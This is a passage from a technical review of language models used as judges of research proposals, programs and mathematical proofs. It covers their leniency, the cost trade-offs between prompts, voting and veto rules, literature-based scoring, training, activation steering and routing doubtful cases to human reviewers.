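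Ho and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-35B on their proposals. Under the standard prompt, the base model rejected 19.0% of the flawed proposals and approved 92.5% of the sound ones. The tuned model rejected 19.2% and approved 92.8%. The totals differ by only one flawed proposal and two sound ones, which suggests that instruction tuning is not the main source of the leniency in this model.

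Under the aggressive prompt, the base model became stricter than the tuned one. It approved 3.4% of the sound proposals, while the tuned model approved 17.2%. Their d′ values were similar, at about 0.4 and 0.3, so they again differed mainly in threshold. Tuning may have made this model less responsive to instructions to be strict.

One pair of models is not enough to establish the effects of assistant training. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) also compared base and tuned judges, but did not treat the differences as effects of tuning because its base models could not apply a rubric properly. Tuning had made them able to judge and may also have changed their preferences. Qwen's base model does seem able to follow the instructions, since it reacted strongly to the aggressive prompt. But its original training text may have included many examples of questions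 and helpful answers, in which case it is not a clean comparison for the effects of assistant training.

Comparing models at several stages of training would be more informative. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models from the base version through training on example answers and then on human preferences. As training progressed, the length and order of short stories affected the models' judgments more, but their preference for predictable writing hardly grew. Training can therefore change some of a judge's biases without changing others. Because the models chose between two stories, the study could not measure a general readiness to approve. Having them judge single research proposals at each stage would test that directly.

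Some LLM reviews do seem agreeable in tone. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) searched reviews of ICLR papers for phrases such as "highly recommend" and "significant contribution". They appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, 21 of 50 by a Qwen model, 16 of 50 by a GPT model and 44 of 192 by people. Llama was also the most lenient model on research proposals. But a model that overrates a paper will naturally praise it, so we can't tell from the phrases whether agreeableness caused the overrating.

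A fixed tendency to please also doesn't explain well why leniency varies so much between tasks. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on one benchmark and among the harshest on another. These ratings are relative to the other judges, so they don't prove that it was too harsh in absolute terms. GPT-4o rejected many correct programs, which is stronger evidence against a general habit of approval. Agreeableness may still contribute when the work is a person's research idea, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

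### A literature made mostly of successes

If the base model is already lenient, the cause may be the text it learned from. Lee (2026) argues in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* that models learn a distorted picture of science because researchers and journals publish successes far more often than failures. Lee cites an analysis of more than 4,600 papers in which the share reporting positive results peaked at 88.6% in 2005. Lee also cites a study of psychology papers in which 96% of ordinary papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the outcome.

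A model trained on this literature might predict that most experiments will succeed. That differs from judging their methods sound, because a drug trial can be well designed and find no effect, or badly designed and report a cure. Lee separates these cases when classifying failures, but a general shortage of negative results affects both.

Lee also cites a review of 82 papers on using machine learning to solve equations for fluids. It found that 93% claimed to beat standard methods, and that 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines. A model trained on many published papers with weak comparisons may treat such comparisons as normal. This could explain why GPT-5.4 identified MUTUD's gaps but did not rate them as serious.

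Lee says the effect on LLM reviewers is untested and proposes two experiments. In the first, models would be given the starting information for 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and would estimate each trial's chance of success. Lee expects them to overestimate the chances of the trials that failed. In the second, models would make the same predictions under five conditions: no added examples, related successes, related failures, both, or both with an explanation of why the failures occurred. Lee predicts successes alone would make the forecasts worse and explained failures would help most.

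*DeepImagine* (2026) reports that language models do predict clinical-trial outcomes poorly, but poor predictions can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. Even a clear optimistic bias would concern trial results rather than research methods. Lee also suggests a more relevant test, which is to give LLM reviewers examples of failed research and check whether they find more methodological errors. The experiment would need sound papers too, because *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* showed that changing the mix of approvals and rejections among the examples can shift a judge's threshold without making it better at telling good work from bad.

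In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) makes a similar argument about automated research systems. Chauhan defines the "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. For psychology, the estimate is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. Chauhan then assumes that a system's search, writing and evaluation stages exaggerate positive evidence by factors of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, which multiply to about 2.2. These factors are rough estimates based on related research, not measurements of an AI system, so they can't confirm that the literature causes lenient judging.

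The results on code count against the simplest version of this explanation. Published programs presumably work more often than not, yet models in Jin and Chen's study rejected many correct ones. Training data may contain far more open discussion of bugs than of failed experiments, which would fit Lee's argument, but this too needs testing. One test would be to continue training two copies of a base model on sets of papers that differ only in how many report failures or contain methodological criticism, then compare the copies' d′ and c on the same proposals. A difference in c alone would mean that the papers had affected the model's leniency, while a higher d′ in the copy trained on more failures and criticism would mean that this training had improved its ability to recognise flawed research.

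## Choosing and improving an evaluator when both errors matter

Researchers have not settled why models approve flawed work, but people who need an evaluator can still choose the one whose mistakes will cost them least. Let π be the share of flawed work in the pool, A the cost of a false approval and R the cost of a false rejection. Then

$$\text{expected cost per item} = \pi \times \text{false-approval rate} \times A + (1-\pi) \times \text{false-rejection rate} \times R$$

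### Choosing a prompt by its expected cost

Ho and colleagues did not publish a cost calculation, but their mean error rates are enough for one. Per proposal, the standard prompt costs 0.740πA + 0.082(1 − π)R, and the aggressive prompt costs 0.199πA + 0.638(1 − π)R. Approving everything costs πA, and rejecting everything costs (1 − π)R. The choice between these four policies depends only on the ratio of the last two costs:

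$$s = \frac{\pi A}{(1-\pi) R}$$

Comparing the policies two at a time gives three break-even points:

- The standard prompt beats approving everything if 0.260πA > 0.082(1 − π)R, so if s > 0.32.
- The aggressive prompt beats the standard one if 0.541πA > 0.556(1 − π)R, so if s > 1.03.
- Rejecting everything beats the aggressive prompt if 0.199πA > 0.362(1 − π)R, so if s > 1.82.

The table translates these values of s into shares of flawed work.

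| Cheapest policy | s | Share flawed, equal costs | Share flawed, false approval costs twice as much | Share flawed, false rejection costs twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | below 0.32 | below 24% | below 14% | below 39% |
| Standard prompt | 0.32–1.03 | 24–51% | 14–34% | 39–67% |
| Aggressive prompt | 1.03–1.82 | 51–65% | 34–48% | 67–78% |
| Reject everything | above 1.82 | above 65% | above 48% | above 78% |

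In an invented example, a laboratory has 100 ideas, 42 of them flawed, and each experiment costs $10,000. A false approval wastes that $10,000. A false rejection forgoes a profit of $5,000 if the sound experiment would have yielded a result worth $15,000, or $20,000 if the result would have been worth $30,000. The next table gives the total loss, compared with a perfect evaluator, for the average model and Claude Opus 4.6.

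| Policy | Loss if a sound result is worth $15,000 | Loss if a sound result is worth $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Run every experiment | $420,000 | $420,000 |
| Average model, standard prompt | $335,000 | $406,000 |
| Average model, aggressive prompt | $269,000 | $824,000 |
| Run no experiments | $290,000 | $1,160,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard prompt | $310,000 | $334,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, aggressive prompt | $214,000 | $507,000 |

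Choosing the wrong prompt can be very expensive, but even with the right one, the average model is only slightly useful. When results are worth $15,000, the average model with the aggressive prompt saves $21,000 compared with running no experiments. When they are worth $30,000, it saves $14,000 with the standard prompt compared with running all of them. Opus saves $76,000 and $86,000 in the same two cases because it is better at telling sound proposals from flawed ones. These figures assume that the laboratory's ideas resemble the benchmark's proposals.

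A new prompt can sometimes reduce both kinds of error. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared a basic prompt with one that asks for more criticism, using the worked mathematical solutions in ProcessBench. For Qwen3-8B, the critical prompt raised recall on both flawed and correct solutions in three of the four problem sets, which is a gain in discrimination by the test described earlier. In the MATH set, for example, recall rose from 58.4% to 66.8% on flawed solutions and from 83.0% to 85.0% on correct ones. In the same set, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B gained only 3.5 points on flawed solutions and lost 25.8 on correct ones. Zhou and colleagues also found that such prompts worked poorly on benchmarks other than the one they were written for.

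### Scores, cut-offs and retrieved literature

An evaluator that gives a score lets the user choose the cut-off. If the score is the probability p that a proposal is flawed, approving the proposal costs pA on average and rejecting it costs (1 − p)R. Approving is therefore cheaper whenever p is below R/(A + R). In the laboratory example, this limit is one third when results are worth $15,000 and two thirds when they are worth $30,000. A model's score out of ten must first be converted to a probability, which the user can estimate from a labelled sample as the share of proposals with that score that are flawed.

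*ScholarEval* (Moussa, Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) presents an evaluator that bases its judgements on published research. A language model lists the methods in a research idea and writes a search query for each. The system searches 285.6 million passages from papers, downloads the papers that the matching passages cite, and extracts their abstracts, methods and results. The language model discards irrelevant papers and summarises the rest. It then describes the evidence for and against each method and suggests improvements. A separate module assesses the idea's contribution.

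ScholarEval's test set contains 117 ideas from artificial intelligence, neuroscience, biochemistry and ecology, and 1,076 points from expert reviews. One point, for instance, is that a brain-imaging study lacks a neutral baseline condition. ScholarEval covered over 20% more of the reviewers' points, in relative terms, than OpenAI Deep Research, a commercial system that searches the web and writes reports. Coverage does not penalise unfounded complaints, but experts in a separate user study also rated ScholarEval's feedback as more valid.

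Ho and colleagues adapted ScholarEval to give each method a soundness score from 0 to 10 and averaged these scores for each proposal. They compared it with direct prompting on the 350 proposals for which ScholarEval found literature on every method, 247 of them sound and 103 flawed. ScholarEval approved every proposal at a cut-off of 5 or 6 and rejected about 3% of the flawed ones at a cut-off of 7. The table compares its results at a cut-off of 8 with those of the two prompts on the same proposals. The d′ and c values follow from the published recalls.

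| Evaluator | Flawed rejected | Sound approved | Macro F1 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarEval, cut-off 8 | 34.0% | 73.3% | 53.6 | 0.21 | −0.52 |
| Standard prompt | 6.8% | 98.0% | 47.5 | 0.56 | −1.77 |
| Aggressive prompt | 90.3% | 26.3% | 44.8 | 0.66 | +0.97 |

Ho and colleagues conclude that the literature makes the evaluator modestly better at this cut-off. ScholarEval has the highest Macro F1 of the three but the lowest d′, so the improvement comes from a more neutral threshold, with no evidence of better discrimination. It rejected 34.0% of the flawed proposals and 26.7% of the sound ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

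The share of flawed work at each score shows the same weakness. About 33% of the proposals scoring between 7 and 8 were flawed, compared with 27% of those scoring 8 or more. Only five proposals scored below 7. A laboratory learns very little from a score that changes the odds of a flaw so slightly, wherever it sets the cut-off. Ho and colleagues also used the same proposals to compare the four cut-offs and to report how well the best one performed, so it might do somewhat worse on new proposals.

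Averaging the scores may be part of the problem. If four of a proposal's methods score 9 and one scores 2, the average is 7.6, even if the weak method is the only one that tests the proposal's central claim. Searching the literature also works better for some faults than for others. Earlier papers can show that a method usually fails, but they can't easily reveal that FreeLM's training data overlaps with its tests.

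### Majority votes and vetoes

Combining several evaluators can better separate sound research from flawed research, but the voting rule also changes the threshold for approval. Suppose three evaluators each have the average error rates under the standard prompt and err independently.

| Rule | Flawed rejected | Sound approved | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 26.0% | 91.8% | 0.75 | −1.02 |
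| Majority of three | 16.8% | 98.1% | 1.11 | −1.52 |
| Reject if any of the three rejects | 59.5% | 77.4% | 0.99 | −0.26 |

The majority vote and the veto both raise d′, but the majority vote is even more lenient than a single evaluator. Each evaluator rejects a flawed proposal only about a quarter of the time, so two of them seldom reject the same one. A veto needs only one rejection, so it catches more flawed proposals but also rejects more sound ones.

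Real evaluators share many of their mistakes, which shrinks these gains. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* describes this with a correlation, ρ, that is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if every vote is the same. A jury made by asking one model several times can be modelled by letting the chance of a correct vote, q, vary from item to item:

$$q \sim \text{Beta}(ps,\ (1-p)s), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

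p is the accuracy of a single vote, and s controls how much q varies between items (it is unrelated to the cost ratio above). If each vote is 70% accurate, the majority of five independent votes would be right 84% of the time. With ρ = 0.7, the majority would be right only about 71% of the time, because most items get five correct votes or five wrong ones.

The measured correlations were at least that high for most models. They ranged from 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and from 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models on LLMBar, the benchmark of misleading answer pairs. Moving from one vote to five raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent, so adding a second model family doesn't guarantee independent judgements.

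Repeated voting can still reduce false rejections. Zhou and colleagues tested it on Hard2Verify, a set of solutions to recent competition problems. When Qwen3-8B voted eight times on each solution, its recall on correct solutions rose from 78.6% to 92.1%, but its recall on flawed ones rose only from 18.0% to 18.8%. Voting improved discrimination by removing occasional false rejections, but it left the model's usual false approvals in place.

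Jain and colleagues compared a majority vote with a "minority veto" on their 5,973 comments about students' programs. The majority of 14 judges caught 19.2% of the invalid comments. Letting any four judges reject a comment raised this to 30.9%, with 95.5% of the valid comments still approved. The veto's d′ was 1.20, compared with 1.08 for a single judge that approves 96% of valid comments and catches 25% of invalid ones, so polling 14 models only slightly improved discrimination. The veto outperformed the majority vote mainly because its threshold was less lenient.

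The veto estimated the share of valid comments much better than it identified the invalid ones. Its estimate was off by at most 2.8 points for any of the six models whose comments had human labels, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote. But based on its recalls, it wrongly approved about 313 comments and wrongly rejected about 248, and these errors largely cancel out in the total. That might satisfy a developer comparing two feedback systems, but not a student who received one of the 313 invalid comments.

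Missing labels also affected the majority vote more than the veto. About 9.7% of the judges' labels were missing at first, mostly because an output did not match the required format. With those labels missing, the majority vote's largest error was 14.8 points, and it fell to 4.8 only after Jain and colleagues recovered most of them. The veto hardly changed, because a missing label cannot count as a rejection.

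Changing the number of votes required for a veto would not fix the remaining errors. More than a quarter of the invalid comments were missed by all 14 judges, so no voting rule could catch them. Only about 58% of the valid comments were recognised as valid by all 14, so letting any single judge veto a comment could reject up to 42% of the valid ones. Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four votes worked best, and that number would have to be worked out again for a different set of judges.

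### Repeated checks of mathematical proofs

*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) applies the strictest veto to proofs, rejecting any in which a single check finds an error. The simplest version repeats the same check of the whole proof. Another divides the proof into short passages and checks each one closely. The "progressive" version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. This saves computation because obvious errors take only one or two checks to find.

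In a test of GPT-5-mini on 1,000 human-graded solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad-style problems, progressive checking raised the share of flawed proofs the model caught from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of correct proofs it accepted from 92% to 85%. Discrimination (d′) rose only from about 1.8 to 1.9, while the decision threshold (c) moved from −0.49 to −0.07. Most of the benefit therefore came from a more neutral threshold, with perhaps a small gain in discrimination. Majority voting made almost no difference in a preliminary experiment.

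The true gain may be larger, because some of the rejected proofs that had been labeled correct contained real errors. Huang and colleagues read a sample of the apparent false rejections and sorted the models' objections.

| Model | Objections read | Baseless | Found a minor error | Found a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
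| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that in most of the cases counted as false rejections, the stronger models had found critical errors. That is true of Gemini, but the share was half for GPT-5-mini and slightly less for GPT-5. The small Qwen model's objections were nearly all baseless, so giving a weak checker a veto mostly adds false rejections. The review corrected labels only for proofs that a model had rejected, so a fair comparison of single and repeated checks would require re-examining a random sample of all the proofs.

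Progressive checking also helped a model improve its own proofs. On the six problems of the 2025 Olympiad, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 out of 42 without checking, 17 when it revised its proofs after repeated whole-proof checks, and 22 with progressive checks. Progressive checking used fewer tokens than repeated whole-proof checking but over seven times as many as answering directly. With only six problems, the score differences could easily change on another set.

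A strict veto suits proofs, which one invalid step can break, but it is riskier for research proposals. GPT-5.4 found gaps even in proposals that it approved, so rejecting every proposal with a gap would probably reproduce its blanket rejections under the aggressive prompt. A better rule for proposals might count only objections that would leave the central claim untested and that a second evaluator confirms. Nobody has yet tested this rule on SoundnessBench.

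### Correcting the total without changing the verdicts

A funder may want to know what share of its proposals is sound without needing a verdict on each one. If a labelled sample gives the evaluator's two error rates, the relation between the approval rate and the share of sound work can be turned round:

$$\text{share sound} = \frac{\text{share approved} - \text{false-approval rate}}{\text{high-soundness recall} - \text{false-approval rate}}$$

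An evaluator with the average rates under the standard prompt would approve 84.4% of the proposals in SoundnessBench. The formula gives (0.844 − 0.740)/(0.918 − 0.740), or 58%, which is the true share of sound proposals. Because the denominator is only 0.178, small errors in the measured rates change the estimate considerably. If the labelled sample had put the false-approval rate at 76% instead of 74%, the estimate would have been 53%. The correction needs more labels when the evaluator is worse at distinguishing sound proposals from flawed ones.

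Jain and colleagues extended this idea to many judges at once. Each of their 14 models judged feedback written by all 14, which gave a table of 196 approval rates. Their regression estimates the share of each model's feedback that is valid, and each judge's recall for valid and invalid comments, by finding the 14 shares and 28 recalls that best fit the table. It also penalises estimates that disagree with the human labels, most heavily for recall on invalid comments.

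The regression needs human labels because a high approval rate can come from good feedback or from lenient judges. With no labelled feedback, its largest error was 15.8 points. With labels for one model's feedback, it did about as well as the minority veto, and with labels for five models, its largest error fell to 1.2 points. Each model's set contains about 1,000 comments, so the most accurate version needed thousands of labels.

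This method corrects only the totals. It does not change any judge's threshold or discrimination, and approved invalid comments stay approved. It also assumes that each judge has the same error rates for every model's feedback. If a new model made subtler mistakes than the models with labelled feedback, that assumption would fail and the corrected estimate would be too high.

### Training on good and bad work

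Training can change both an evaluator's threshold and its discrimination. D'Souza and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to score answers to scientific questions from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, including correctness and readability. They made bad answers by damaging ordinary ones. Some changes were severe, such as adding unrelated sports news, and others were subtle, such as adding a sentence from an answer on a related topic.

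The untrained model gave some severely damaged answers more than 4 out of 5 for correctness. The researchers first trained it to imitate four models' scores for undamaged answers, which made it even more generous. They then used a form of reinforcement learning that shows the model a good and a bad evaluation of the same answer and rewards it for preferring the good one. A good evaluation gave a severely damaged answer a 1 and a subtly damaged answer a 3 or less.

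Training this second stage on damaged answers alone mainly moved the model's threshold, making it too harsh. Training on a mixture of damaged and undamaged answers worked better, because the model then distinguished better between the kinds of answer it was trained on. It gave fairly high scores to undamaged answers, about 3 to subtly damaged ones and about 1 to severely damaged ones.

It is less clear whether the model became a better judge of science. The test answers contained the same kinds of damage as the training answers, and the model's scores closely matched the targets it had learned. It may have learned to detect sports news and out-of-place sentences without becoming better at checking an argument. The study also had no human ratings to confirm that the undamaged answers, written by language models, deserved high scores.

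For research proposals, the training set would need sound plans and plans with realistic flaws, such as the pairs in *Tampered ML*. Testing the trained model on SoundnessBench, whose flaws occurred naturally, would show whether it had learned to recognise flaws other than the planted ones.

### Steering strictness inside the model

Zhou and colleagues changed a model's strictness without retraining it or rewording its prompt. Their models check a mathematical solution one step at a time, writing a paragraph about each step. The researchers suspected that a model is already inclined to accept or reject a step before it writes the paragraph, and that this inclination can be detected in its activations at the preceding paragraph break.

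To find it, they had a model check each of 500 flawed solutions 16 times. They kept the solutions for which it sometimes found the error and sometimes approved everything. They then subtracted the average activations before false approvals from the average activations before correct rejections. The difference is a direction towards strictness in the model's activations. They found a direction towards leniency in the same way, using correct solutions.

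Adding the strict direction at every paragraph break reduced Qwen3-8B's false approvals by up to a third, and adding the lenient direction reduced its false rejections by up to 57%. Each change increased the other kind of error, so this uniform steering mainly moves the approval threshold, as a strict or lenient prompt does.

The improved method, VerifySteer, adjusts the steering for each solution. A small classifier uses the model's activations to estimate whether the solution is correct. VerifySteer then makes the model stricter if the solution is probably wrong, makes it more lenient if the solution is probably right, and doesn't steer it if the classifier is unsure. It also skips steering at paragraph breaks where the activations already point in the intended direction.

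Compared with the critical prompt alone, VerifySteer raised Qwen3-1.7B's recall on both flawed and correct solutions in all four ProcessBench sets. In the MATH set, recall rose from 18.0% to 21.5% on flawed solutions and from 58.4% to 69.2% on correct ones. The model therefore got better at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, although it still missed most of the errors. ProcessBench also measures recall on flawed solutions more strictly than SoundnessBench does, because the model must identify the first wrong step.

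VerifySteer also helped FARE-20B, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B with extra training as an evaluator. On Hard2Verify, its recall rose from 28.5% to 37.3% on flawed solutions and from 76.2% to 81.0% on correct ones. The second gain is weak evidence because the percentages are consistent with only 42 correct solutions, which would mean FARE-20B approved just two more.

Much of the improvement probably comes from the classifier. Steering alone can only make the model stricter or more lenient, while the classifier adds information about which solutions are likely to be wrong. Comparing VerifySteer with the classifier's own verdicts would show how much the steering adds. Anyone adapting the method to research proposals would need a classifier that detects flawed plans, and building one is much of the original problem. They would also need access to the model's activations, which companies do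 not usually provide for models such as GPT and Claude.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

Ho and colleagues suggest that reliable screening will need training, calibration or human review as well as better prompts. One way to limit human review is to run both the standard and aggressive prompts and ask a person only when the verdicts differ. Suppose an average model judges 100 proposals, 42 of them flawed, and the aggressive prompt rejects every proposal that the standard one rejects.

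| | Sound proposals | Flawed proposals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both prompts approve | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| The prompts disagree | 32 | 23 | 55 |
| Both prompts reject | 5 | 11 | 16 |

People would have to read 55 of the 100 proposals. If they judged all 55 correctly, 13 wrong verdicts would remain, compared with 36 for the standard prompt alone. But if they made errors at the same rates as the twelve researchers who judged the benchmark's proposals, the combined system would disagree with the ICLR labels about 29 times, compared with about 28 for researchers reading all 100. The system would therefore be about as accurate as the researchers with roughly half the reading, provided that the doubtful proposals are no harder for people to judge than the rest.

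The 29 proposals approved under both prompts still include 8 flawed ones, so a person should also check a random sample of the automatic approvals and rejections. Without these checks, nobody would notice if the evaluator's error rates changed.

### What to report about an evaluator

Anyone who publishes an evaluator's results should report both error rates and the number of sound and flawed items used to measure them. Readers can then judge the evaluator by how much each error matters to them and what share of the work they evaluate is flawed, which they can't do from accuracy or Macro F1 alone.

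The two rates depend on the exact prompt, the model version, the sampling temperature and any cut-off or voting rule, so a report needs to include these too. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* recommends also giving the number of usable outputs, the rule for unreadable ones, and the correlation between jurors' errors. The rule for unreadable outputs mattered in its own experiment, where two models debated which of two answers was better and the system counted an unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for the first answer. Debate changed accuracy by up to 32 points, but the system did not record how often it applied this rule, so the results don't show how much of the change came from the debate.

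All of this requires a human-labelled sample, which should be separate from the items used to choose the prompt or cut-off and include enough of both sound and flawed items. With 100 flawed proposals and a false-approval rate of 74%, the margin of error is about 9 points either way. In a pool like Jain and colleagues', where 7.5% of the items are invalid, a random sample would need more than 1,300 labels to include 100 invalid items. Sampling more heavily from the evaluator's rejections, where flawed work is more common, takes fewer labels, but the results then need to be weighted to match the full pool.

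A report on Claude Opus 4.6 as an evaluator could state that, under the aggressive prompt at a temperature of 0.2, the model approved 27.8% of 458 flawed proposals and rejected 33.6% of 641 sound ones, each with a margin of error of about 4 points. It should also state that the labels came from ICLR reviewers who had read the full papers, and that a researcher who read only the proposals disagreed with about one label in five.
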